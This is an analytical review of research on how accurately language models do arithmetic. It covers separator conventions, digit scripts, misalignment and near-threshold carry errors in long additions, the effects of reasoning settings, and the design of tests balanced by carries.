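In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept ordinary digits and changed only the punctuation. They compared six conventions and estimated how common each was in four large collections of training text. The last column gives the estimated odds of a correct answer relative to those for the first convention, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

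| Convention | Example | Share in training text | Relative odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commas, decimal point | 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 1 |
| Periods, decimal comma | 922.436,38 | 6.6% | 0.10 |
| Thin spaces, decimal comma | 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 0.23 |
| Thin spaces, decimal point | 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 0.37 |
| Apostrophes, decimal comma | 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 0.28 |
| Indian grouping | 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | 0.26 |

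When the models could answer in any format, most were about as accurate on these numbers as on unpunctuated ones. Accuracy was generally somewhat lower for conventions other than the first, which some models handled as well as no punctuation or better. The task was harder when the answer had to be in the same format as the question, and two solved examples then raised accuracy by 20 to 60 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore came from following an unfamiliar convention rather than from calculating.

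Rarity can't fully explain the ranking. Apostrophes are the rarest separator, but models do much worse with periods. Reddy and colleagues point out that groups of digits separated by periods often appear in internet addresses, which people don't add. A simpler explanation is that periods are ambiguous. In German, 4.359 means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, while in English it means a little over four. A model that uses the English reading will give a wrong number even if it adds correctly, and the researchers' error analysis would count this as an arithmetic error.

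Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with all the formats. Reddy and colleagues consider its single-digit tokens a likely contributing factor, since none of the other three models used them. But their appendix weakens that explanation by showing that Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that also uses single-digit tokens, performed about as well as the large models with its best prompt. Solved examples also removed nearly all of Gemini's formatting errors, so part of its low score came from how it wrote its answers.

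### What the regression estimates

Scripts differ in several ways at once, including how many tokens they need. Reddy and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression to estimate each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. In words, their equation is

log(odds of a correct answer) = baseline + script + operation + prompt + (−0.027 × number of digits) + (−0.198 × tokens per digit) + model + problem

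The last two terms make it a mixed-effects regression. They allow for some models being better than others and some problems being harder. Without them, the regression would treat thousands of answers to the same 336 problems as independent and overstate the certainty of its results.

The equation predicts the logarithm of the odds, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the factor that multiplies the odds. For tokens per digit, e^(−0.198) is 0.82, so each additional token per digit lowers the odds of a correct answer by 18 percent. Accuracy of 50 percent would fall to about 45 percent, and accuracy of 80 percent to about 77 percent. The table gives some of the other estimates.

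| Change | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more token per digit | −0.198 | 0.82 |
| Perso-Arabic instead of ordinary digits | −1.287 | 0.28 |
| Devanagari | −1.995 | 0.14 |
| Chinese | −3.544 | 0.03 |
| Operation word in the script's language | 0.369 | 1.45 |
| Whole question in that language | 0.238 | 1.27 |
| Whole question in that language, with digit mapping | 0.581 | 1.79 |

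The number of tokens explains only a small part of the penalty. A Devanagari digit takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a byte-level tokenizer needs at most three tokens for it. Going from one token for three digits to three tokens for one digit would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 0.59. The coefficient for the script multiplies them by a further 0.14.

Digit mappings also help less than the paper's summary suggests. Reddy and colleagues write that prompting can greatly narrow the gap, but in the regression, the prompt with a mapping would raise an accuracy of 20 percent to about 31 percent. Some of that gain comes from the change of language, and the mapping by itself multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. The mapping may help more in some scripts than in others, but the regression fits a single effect for each prompt across all scripts.

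The fit excludes Gemini 2.5 Pro because its accuracy was consistently low, and five scripts (Adlam, Osmanya, N'Ko, Balinese and Javanese) because accuracy on them was often zero. It covers the remaining three models and fifteen scripts besides ordinary digits. The estimates therefore describe the milder cases and probably understate the penalty for the full test.

The tokens-per-digit coefficient also doesn't prove that better tokenization would improve arithmetic. The regression has a separate term for each script, so the coefficient depends on differences within a script, largely between models. A developer that uses more Hindi training text may well end up with both a tokenizer that handles Devanagari efficiently and a model trained on more Devanagari digits. The regression doesn't measure training data, so it can't separate the effect of tokenization from the effect of that extra training.

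### What a change of notation isolates

Changing the notation keeps the values, the operation and the carries the same, so mathematical difficulty can't explain a change in accuracy. Splitting the same text into different tokens comes closest to isolating the tokenizer's effect, because the characters stay the same. Adding commas works almost as well, provided that the tester also tries other separators and checks the effect of extra tokens.

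Digits in another script differ from ordinary digits in how often the model has seen them, how many tokens they take and which symbols the model must write. The resulting drop in accuracy is a fair measure of how well a model handles, say, Devanagari digits in practice, but a poor measure of how well it knows the rules of arithmetic. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because switching from ordinary digits to Devanagari may triple the number of tokens for one model and leave it unchanged for another.

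Symbols that replace digits can distract a model with their usual meanings, even when the prompt defines every one. De Leeuw et al. gave models a dictionary that replaced each digit and operator with a word or punctuation mark, so that 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". Across their tests, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 always recognized that they had to add, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek r1 sometimes answered the sentence instead.

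## Adding numbers of up to one hundred digits

Most of the studies so far stopped at numbers of about 20 digits. Bie and colleagues went up to 100, always with two numbers of equal length. A model has few chances to go wrong in a three-digit sum, and a wrong answer reveals little about the error, whereas a wrong answer with a hundred digits often shows where the calculation failed.

### The accuracy curves

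The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Each system answered 10,000 random problems, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The seven systems date from 2024 and 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution, and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google.

Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew. Most already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but some models were more accurate at certain lengths than at shorter ones. Bie and colleagues plot accuracy by length without listing the values. According to their error counts, at least 17,971 of the 70,000 answers, or 26 percent, were wrong across all systems and lengths.

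Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate in the run with code execution, which serves as a control. The model had to copy both numbers into a script and then copy out the result, so it could usually read and reproduce numbers of this length. Most of its errors without code must therefore have come from the addition.

### A shifted number and a missed carry

Most of the wrong answers come from two kinds of error. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted left or right. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the second number one place to the right gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues count a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits match such a shifted sum, for a shift of up to ten places either way. There are 20 possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, so a random answer would match about 0.002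 percent of the time.

A close carry error happens next to a column whose total, including any carry into it, is either 9, just too low to produce a carry, or 10, just high enough. In 347 + 251 = 598, the tens column totals 9, and a model that carries anyway starts its answer with 6. In 347 + 261 = 608, the tens column totals 10, and a model that misses the carry starts with 5. Bie and colleagues check whether the leftmost wrong digit is one too high with a total of 9 to its right, or one too low with a total of 10 to its right. In random sums, a digit that is one too high has a total of 9 beside it only about one time in ten, so few unrelated errors would qualify by chance.

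| Model | Errors explained by the two kinds | Digits per token | Usual shift of the second number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place to the right |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places to the right |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places to the right |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | mixed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place to the right |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place to the right |

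Most errors by Claude Opus 4.1 were close carries, while most by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

The usual shift matches the size of a token. Models with single-digit tokens tend to shift a number by one place, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o tend to shift it by three. In every model except GPT-5, the error nearly always shifted the second number to the right. Bie and colleagues suggest that this comes from the habit of writing the longer number first. A model used to this order might treat the first number as longer even when both have the same length.

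Ni attributes failures on long numbers to positional encoding, the part of a model that represents each token's position, because it works poorly over distances longer than those in training. That would explain misalignment better than it explains close carries, where the model usually aligns the columns correctly.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann give a more specific explanation for failures on close carries in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025). They argue that models choose each digit by looking just one column to the right. In 347 + 251, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units, two columns away, carry. In 347 + 261, the tens digits add up to 10, so looking one column away is enough. Among columns that total 9 or 10 in random sums, about half total 10, but Bie and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately. If models fail equally often on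 both, a short lookahead can't be the main cause.

The kind of error also affects the score under any rule that gives partial credit. Among wrong answers to sums of 40 to 80 digits, close carries usually left the answer only a few edits away from the correct one, while a misalignment could make nearly every digit wrong. Under digit match, a model that misses carries would score far higher than one that misaligns, even if both got the same number of sums right.

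### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5's accuracy rises and falls every three digits as the numbers get longer, and the pattern is clearest on longer numbers. To show this, Bie and colleagues grouped the lengths by their remainder when divided by three and plotted each group separately. Accuracy was higher for lengths that are multiples of three than for either of the other groups, by clearly more than the standard error.

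The tokenizer may explain this, because it splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. A 99-digit number becomes 33 full tokens, while a 100-digit number ends in a one-digit token and a 98-digit number in a two-digit token. GPT-5 made more mistakes when its operands contained these short tokens. When the number of digits is a multiple of three, splitting from the left also gives the same groups as splitting from the right, which Singh and Strouse had found to help earlier OpenAI models.

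Trouble with answers longer than the operands caused most of GPT-3.5's errors, but it doesn't explain the cycle. The sum of two random numbers of the same length is one digit longer about 60 percent of the time, and this share barely changes with length, whereas the ending of the operands changes from one length to the next.

In a second analysis, Bie and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the rate of misalignment errors by length for all the models. The transform measures how strongly a series repeats at each possible interval. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all had a clear peak at an interval of three, while the three models with single-digit tokens had none.

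A test that samples only some lengths can therefore favour or penalize GPT-5 by accident. Lengths of 3, 6, 9 and 12 digits are all multiples of three, while none of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 is. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no such three-digit cycle, so switching from one set of lengths to the other could change the gap between the two models even if neither model changed. Testing three consecutive lengths, such as 49, 50 and 51, gives equal weight to each remainder after division by three.

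Bie and colleagues caution that the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign more often overall, so it would be wrong to conclude that three-digit tokens cause more misalignment. Longer tokens may reduce misalignment, with short tokens at the end of a number undoing part of the benefit. The comparison can't settle this, because all three single-digit models come from Google and the others come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies' models differ in much more than their tokenizers.

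### Independent errors at close carries

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of close carry errors. Suppose a sum has n columns that total 9 or 10, and the language model mishandles each with the same probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. It gets the first one right with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n with probability

accuracy = (1 − p)^n

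About one column in five is close, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15 close columns. If p is 5 percent, accuracy at n = 15 is 0.95^15, or 46 percent. The table gives other cases.

| Length | Typical number of close columns | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 digits | 4 | 96% | 81% | 66% |
| 50 digits | 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 75 digits | 15 | 86% | 46% | 21% |
| 100 digits | 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |

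The formula also predicts where the first error should fall. The chance of getting exactly i close columns right and then failing is p(1 − p)^i. If p is 5 percent, about 50 of 1,000 sums would first go wrong at the first close column from the left, but only 24 at the fifteenth, because about half of the sums would already have gone wrong.

To test this, Bie and colleagues took the sums with exactly 15 close columns that a model had either answered correctly or got wrong through a close carry error. They set p to match the model's overall error rate on those sums, then compared the predicted positions of the first error with the actual ones. The match was often good, and best for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close column, which fits their generally better accuracy on the lowest digits.

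They chose p to fit the error rate, so only the positions of the errors test the idea. Since n was always 15, the test can't show whether the same p would predict accuracy on sums with 5 or 30 close columns.

Evidence from other lengths counts against a constant p. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models three repetitive tasks, one of them the addition of equal-length numbers, with all tools switched off. If each step had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. On all 19 combinations of model and task, it instead stayed high for longer and then fell more steeply. Several curves with two adjustable parameters fitted about equally well. One of them was

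accuracy = exp(−β × N × α^(N − 1))

where N is the length and β the error rate at the start. If α is 1, the error rate per step is constant and the curve is exponential. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10, so errors per step became more frequent as the task grew longer.

Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps are correlated, but errors that are independent within each sum could also produce the curves. Accuracy will still fall faster than exponentially if p is higher in a 300-digit sum than in a 75-digit one. The two studies can therefore both be right, with p roughly constant within sums of one length but larger in longer sums. They also counted different errors, since Hou and colleagues included every kind, including misalignments.

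Close columns may not all be equally hard. Dalton built special sets of additions for the three versions of Olmo 3. The models got 96.8 to 100 percent right when a carry ran through every column, but 65.6 to 73.8 percent when the digits only suggested a long run of carries. A regular pattern may be easy to recognize, so p may depend on the neighbouring digits as well as on the column itself. This is one reason to balance a test by carries as well as length.

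### What the test leaves out

The operands in each sum had equal lengths, so both their first and last digits lined up. This may make alignment easier than in a sum such as 12345678 + 12. The test therefore doesn't measure how often these models misalign numbers of different lengths, or whether putting the longer number first helps, as it did for Gemma-2-2B.

With 100 problems per length, an accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5 points. The difference between two neighbouring lengths has a standard error of about 7 points, so a single peak or dip is weak evidence of a real difference. Bie and colleagues add a moving average over ten lengths, which lowers the standard error to about 1.6 points. But each window contains three or four multiples of three, so the average mostly smooths out GPT-5's three-length cycle. Pooling all lengths with the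 same remainder when divided by three puts about 3,300 problems in each group, enough to detect a difference of a few points.

The lenient scoring rule hardly affects the accuracy figures, but it matters more for the error types. If a reply contains several wrong numbers, the rule keeps the one nearest the correct sum, so it could count some replies as close carries even though their final answers were much further off.

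Bie and colleagues report results for a single prompt. They tried several others, and none gave significantly better accuracy. This is a good answer to the objection that they chose a bad prompt, but it doesn't show that the models would rank the same under another, since a change can help one model and hurt another while leaving the best scores about the same. They also argue that an intelligent system should not depend much on wording when the intent is clear, but whether the models meet that standard needs testing. They don't say whether any of the prompts wrote the numbers with commas, which had greatly helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

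### How much reasoning a model may use

Bie and colleagues ask for just the answer, but a reasoning model can write thousands of hidden tokens first. They don't state how much reasoning they allowed each model, which can matter more than anything else in the setup. Among models from 2025, Hou and colleagues found that accuracy on addition fell to half at about 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. They put ten sums in each prompt, so the workload per reply also differed from that of the 100-digit test.

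Kreitner and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on 500 additions and subtractions, at both their lowest and highest reasoning settings. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and included decimals and negatives. The table gives exact-match accuracy, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets.

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% (21) | 98.4% (3,779) |
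| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% (108) | 91.0% (4,761) |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% (13) | 92.4% (5,515) |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% (22) | 92.0% (3,899) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% (22) | 84.0% (3,084) |

The order of the first two models depends on the reasoning setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 5.6 points at the low setting, though the comparison is unequal because Gemini used five times as many tokens. At the high setting, Gemini trailed by 7.4 points. The setting matters even more in multiplication. GPT-5 got 14.2 percent of problems right at its lowest setting and 97.8 percent at its highest, where it used 8,749 tokens per problem.

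More reasoning can also make errors rarer but more severe. Kreitner and colleagues report a second score, which is roughly the fraction of leading digits that are right before the first mistake. With more reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro got more answers exactly right, but its second score fell from 99.6 to 97.4 percent. These figures imply that its wrong answers had about 98 percent of their digits right before the first mistake at the low reasoning setting, and about 71 percent at the high one.

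Models at the same reasoning setting can do different amounts of reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models repeat a correct answer, Claude Opus 5.5 used an average of 252 tokens at its low setting, while GPT-6.2 Astra used 14 at its low setting and 204 at its very high one. Token use also varies from problem to problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, wrote more tokens for sums with carries than for sums without them at its low, medium and high settings. Testers therefore have to report how many tokens each model used, as well as its setting.

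Another way to use more computation is to attempt a problem repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability a on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − a)^K. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of one to ten digits. Every model solved every ordinary addition at least once. On three-digit additions in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, a small DeepSeek model got 8 percent right on the first attempt and 98 percent within 32 attempts. The formula gives 93 percent for a = 8 percent and K = 32.

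Those two scores describe the same model, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of attempts. Counting a problem as solved when at least one attempt is correct is also generous, because a user with 32 different answers still has to find the right one. A stricter standard requires every attempt to be correct. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9 percent of the problems at least once in four attempts at both the low and very high reasoning settings. It solved 90.7 percent all four times at the low setting and 97.5 percent at the very high one. On that exam, extra reasoning made the model more consistent but didn't help it solve more problems.

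### Models from late 2026

By October 2026, the leading models could add 100-digit numbers almost without error when allowed to reason at length. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on 20 sums at each of five lengths, with no tools and at most 32,768 tokens per reply, including reasoning. The test was mainly meant to compare them with a small model that adds column by column on an external sheet and is provably exact at any length. The table shows how many of the 20 sums six of the ten models got right at each length, all at high reasoning settings, with the number of replies that ran out of tokens in brackets.

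| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 (1) | 9 (8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 (17) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 (2) | 0 (15) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 (9) | 0 (18) | 0 (20) |

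The numbers that models have difficulty adding are now much longer. But 20 correct sums out of 20 don't prove perfect accuracy, since a model that is right 86 percent of the time would get all 20 right in about one test out of 20. None of the five lengths leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by three, so the test can't reveal a cycle like GPT-5's. The results also don't show how much of the progress since 2025 would remain if the models had to answer immediately, because Mohsenvand ran them only at high reasoning settings.

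Scores also depend on how unfinished replies are counted. At 100 digits, gpt-oss-120b got 10 of 20 sums right, but 9 of its 10 failures came from running out of tokens. It scores 50 percent if these count as wrong, as they do here, and 91 percent if the tester excludes them, as Dalton did. The first figure measures how often the model adds correctly within the token limit, and the second measures how often it is correct when it finishes.

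A token limit also favours models whose tokenizers put more digits in each token. Copying out a 1,000-digit number takes 1,000 tokens for a model with single-digit tokens but 334 for one with three-digit tokens, so the same limit leaves the second model more tokens for working out the answer.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out of tokens. Their seven wrong sums were complete answers that differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers looked just like its correct ones, so a user could not have told them apart without a calculator.

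## Problems matched by carries as well as by length

The multiplication 40 × 22 = 880 involves no carries, while 99 × 55 = 5445 involves three, because the units column totals 45, the tens column 94 and the hundreds column 54, including carries. A test that sorts problems only by length would treat the two as equally hard, since both multiply two-digit numbers.

### Carries within a length tier

Bolton and colleagues gave their 16,991 multiplications to five small models, with a prompt containing only the problem and an equals sign. Within each length tier, they compared problems with no carry columns, with one or two, and with more than two. Accuracy fell from each group to the next, except for three-digit by four-digit problems, where there were too few carry-free problems to judge.

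Carrying may not be the whole reason. Only 375 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers multiply without a carry, and 253 of those (67 percent) include a multiple of ten, compared with 19 percent of all pairs. A zero leaves less to multiply, so 40 × 22 is easier than 99 × 55 for more than one reason. A tester can't fully separate these effects, because multiplying without a carry requires small digits.

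Length is an equally rough guide to difficulty. Multiplying a two-digit number by a four-digit one involves six digits, as does multiplying two three-digit numbers, but Gemma 4 E2B got 11.6 percent of the first kind right and 2.6 percent of the second. One likely reason is that the middle column of a three-by-three multiplication adds three products of digits, while no column adds more than two when one number has only two digits.

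### One set of scores, several totals

Gemma 4 E2B's average over the five larger tiers is 24.7 percent if every problem counts equally and 14.6 percent if every tier does. These are the scores behind both figures:

| Tier | Accuracy | Problems in the test | Possible pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 2 digits | 40% | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| 2 × 3 digits | 18% | 3,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 × 4 digits | 11.6% | 1,000 | 810,000 |
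| 3 × 3 digits | 2.6% | 3,000 | 810,000 |
| 3 × 4 digits | 0.8% | 1,000 | 8,100,000 |

If a tester instead drew problems at random from all possible pairs, 83 percent would come from the last tier and the expected score would be 2 percent.

Equal weights can also raise the score. The full test has two more tiers, in which at least one number has a single digit. Gemma's published score on all seven tiers is 28.8 percent, which implies that it got at least 94 percent of those easy problems right. Weighting all seven tiers equally would therefore raise its score to 38 or 39 percent.

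### How close a column is to carrying

Counting carries treats them all as equally hard. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the difficulty depends on how close a column comes to receiving a different carry. They measure this with the carry potential, which is the sum of everything to the right of a column, divided by the column's place value. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, it is

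(23 + 92 + 36) / 100 = 1.51

The correct carry is the whole-number part, here 1. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds down. A potential of 1.51 leaves plenty of room for error, but at 1.96 a small overestimate turns a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of the potential, then

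P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.05, the chance of a wrong carry is practically zero at 1.51, 2 percent at 1.90, 21 percent at 1.96 and 50 percent at 2.00.

To test this, Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so that one error couldn't cause another. Off-by-one errors peaked where the potential was near a whole number, and the formula fitted the error rates well with σ at about 0.05 (R² = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. If potentials were evenly spread, these three values would mean wrong carries in about 4, 10 and 20 percent of columns.

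A further experiment supports the idea that carries are the weak point. The researchers used probes to decode each column's digit sum and carry from the network's activations, then recalculated the answer digit from the two and got 86.7 percent of digits right. Using the true carry instead of the decoded one raised this to 96.0 percent, while using the true digit sum raised it only to 90.5 percent.

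The close carries that Bie and colleagues found in long sums fit the same explanation. In a sum of two numbers, a column that totals 9 or 10 gives the next column a potential between 0.9 and 1.1. The two groups used different models and methods, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that such columns are hard.

Bolton and colleagues tried the same formula on multiplication, using Qwen3.5-2B's answers to the two-digit pairs. It predicted the error rates worse than their average would have (R² = −1.74). They point out that multiplication requires adding several partial products, and that the potential varies far more. It stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers, but reaches 17 in 99 × 99.

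Near-threshold carries may still cause errors in multiplication despite this failure. The formula uses the same σ for every problem, but a model may well estimate a potential of 17 less precisely than a potential of 1. In Wen and colleagues' own results, σ grows as the task gets harder. Fitting the formula only to products with small carries would be a fairer test, but Bolton and colleagues don't report such a fit.

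### Errors that stay odd or even

Qwen3.5-2B's errors give a better reason to doubt that carries explain most failures in multiplication. A carry that is off by one changes a digit's parity, from even to odd or the reverse. But 92.7 percent of the 3,542 wrong digits the model wrote in the tens column had the same parity as the correct digit. Off-by-one carries can therefore account for at most 7.3 percent of these errors.

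The 92.7 percent needs to be compared with how often parity would match by chance. Four of the nine wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one, so wrong digits chosen at random would match 44.4 percent of the time. A model that writes some digits more often than others could score much higher without tracking parity. Bolton and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline for each column from how often the model wrote each digit there.

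In the tens column, this baseline was also about 44 percent, so the result stands. The baseline made a large difference in the units column, where it was 79.1 percent. It was that high because three-quarters of all products are even (a product is odd only when both numbers are odd), and the model's units digits were mostly even too. The model's wrong units digits had the right parity 89.8 percent of the time, which is close to 92.7 percent but only 10.7 percentage points above the baseline.

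The pattern was much weaker or absent in the other models:

| Model | Accuracy on all 16,991 problems | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Qwen3.5-2B did make carry errors in the higher columns, where 64 percent of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85 percent in the hundred-thousands column were off by one. Only the largest products have these columns. A count of carries may therefore describe the difficulty of the leading digits reasonably well but fail to account for most errors in the middle digits.

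### Looking one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues give a different reason why some carries are harder than others: models look only one column to the right when they choose a digit. That is enough for the hundreds digit of 147 + 293 = 440, because the tens digits, 4 and 9, add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever happens in the units column. It is not enough for 147 + 255 = 402, where the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units column and the model has to guess between 3 and 4.

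The researchers tested this with 100 problems of each of five kinds. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Do the tens digits settle it? | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | Yes | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | Yes | 100% | 99% | 100% |
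| Carry from the units through the tens | 246 + 155 | No | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| No carry, but tens digits add up to 9 | 256 + 142 | No | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma made nearly all their errors where the account predicts them, including on sums without a carry. But they did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they must have had some information about the units.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that looking ahead one column would get 97.4 percent of hundreds digits right on random sums, which is close to what they measured. However, they treat all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. In fact, 9 is the most common total, coming up about one time in ten, so the prediction should be about 95 percent. With one solved example in the prompt, Mistral scored 97.5 percent and Gemma 98.0 percent. These scores also suggest that the account is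 better at predicting which sums cause trouble than how often a model gets them wrong.

Llama-3, which writes a three-digit answer as a single token, was nearly perfect on all five kinds. On six-digit sums, which need two tokens, its accuracy dropped sharply on the last digit of the first token if a carry had to travel from the tens through the hundreds. A test of three-digit sums matched by carries would therefore include a difficulty for Mistral and Gemma but not for Llama-3.

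### Additions balanced by carries

Dalton built an addition test that controls both length and carries. It has 128 problems at each of three lengths (two, four and six digits). At each length, 16 problems have no carries, 16 have a single carry, 16 have a carry through every column, and 16 look as if they will produce a long run of carries but don't. The other 64 are random problems balanced by their number of carries.

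For all three versions of Olmo 3, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. At a given length, it didn't fall steadily as the longest run of carries grew, and problems with a carry through every column were the easiest group.

That result may depend on very few different problems. Only 98 of the 128 problems at each length are distinct, and random six-digit sums almost never repeat, so the repeats must involve the constructed groups. Two groups of one problem repeated 16 times each would account for all 30 duplicates, though Dalton doesn't list where they are. The only four-digit problem Dalton found in Olmo's public post-training data was 9999 + 1 = 10000, which has a carry in every column. The high score may therefore reflect a familiar problem more than an ability to handle long runs of carries.

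The scores also depend on how Dalton combines the groups. On six-digit problems, the three versions score 68, 60 and 73 percent when each answer has equal weight, but 64, 55 and 70 percent when each carry-run length has equal weight.

A balanced test can also become unbalanced when problems are dropped after the models have answered. Dalton's comparison of direct answers with written working kept only the problems that a model finished both ways. The version from the first training stage finished almost all of them, while the last-stage version often failed to finish long problems. Two-digit problems therefore made up 33 percent of the first version's remaining problems and 44 percent of the last version's.

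| Problems included | First stage, answer only | Last stage, answer only | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All that each version finished (383 and 291) | 79.1% | 86.9% | 7.8 points |
| The 290 that both versions finished | 86.6% | 86.9% | 0.3 points |

Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the difference in problems. The first-stage version had got only about 56 percent of the other 93 problems right, while the last-stage version had left almost all of them unfinished, so they didn't count towards its score. Dalton uses the 290 shared problems to compare how much the two versions gained from written working. That is the right choice, but it leaves out the last-stage version's failures to finish.

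### Why studies disagree about carries

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, 2024) found that the number of carries predicted addition errors well for most of the models they tested. Singh and Strouse (2024) found no clear trend with the number of carries, and Dalton found no steady trend with the length of carry runs. Bie and colleagues found errors concentrated near the point where a column starts to carry, as did Wen and colleagues.

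These findings are compatible, because the studies measured different things. Five sums show how far the measures can diverge:

| Sum | Carries | Longest run of carries | Columns totalling 9 or 10 | Digits that a one-column lookahead must guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 347 + 231 = 578 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 788 + 767 = 1555 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
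| 999 + 1 = 1000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The sum 788 + 767 is one of the two hardest in the table by number of carries, but it is as easy as 347 + 231 by the last two measures, because every column is far from the threshold.

The range of lengths explains much of the remaining disagreement. Zhou and colleagues used numbers of 1 to 100 digits, and longer sums have more chances to carry. Their count of carries is partly a measure of length, so it would predict errors even if carrying were easy. Singh and Strouse used only seven to nine digits, which removes most of that effect. For addition without written working, the evidence favours near-threshold columns as the better measure once length is fixed. No study in this group has compared all the measures on the same problems and models.

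### Hard for people and hard for models

Carries are a natural measure of difficulty because they make addition harder for people. According to the review *Word problems*, children and adults are slower and make more errors on 14 + 9 than on 11 + 12, although both equal 23. Zhou and colleagues chose the number of carries because, of the measures they considered, it best matched how hard people expected an addition to be. Difficulty on their scale is roughly the percentage of people expected to get the sum wrong. It is 35 for 24427 + 7120, which has one carry, and 65 for 47309068053 + 95464, which has three.

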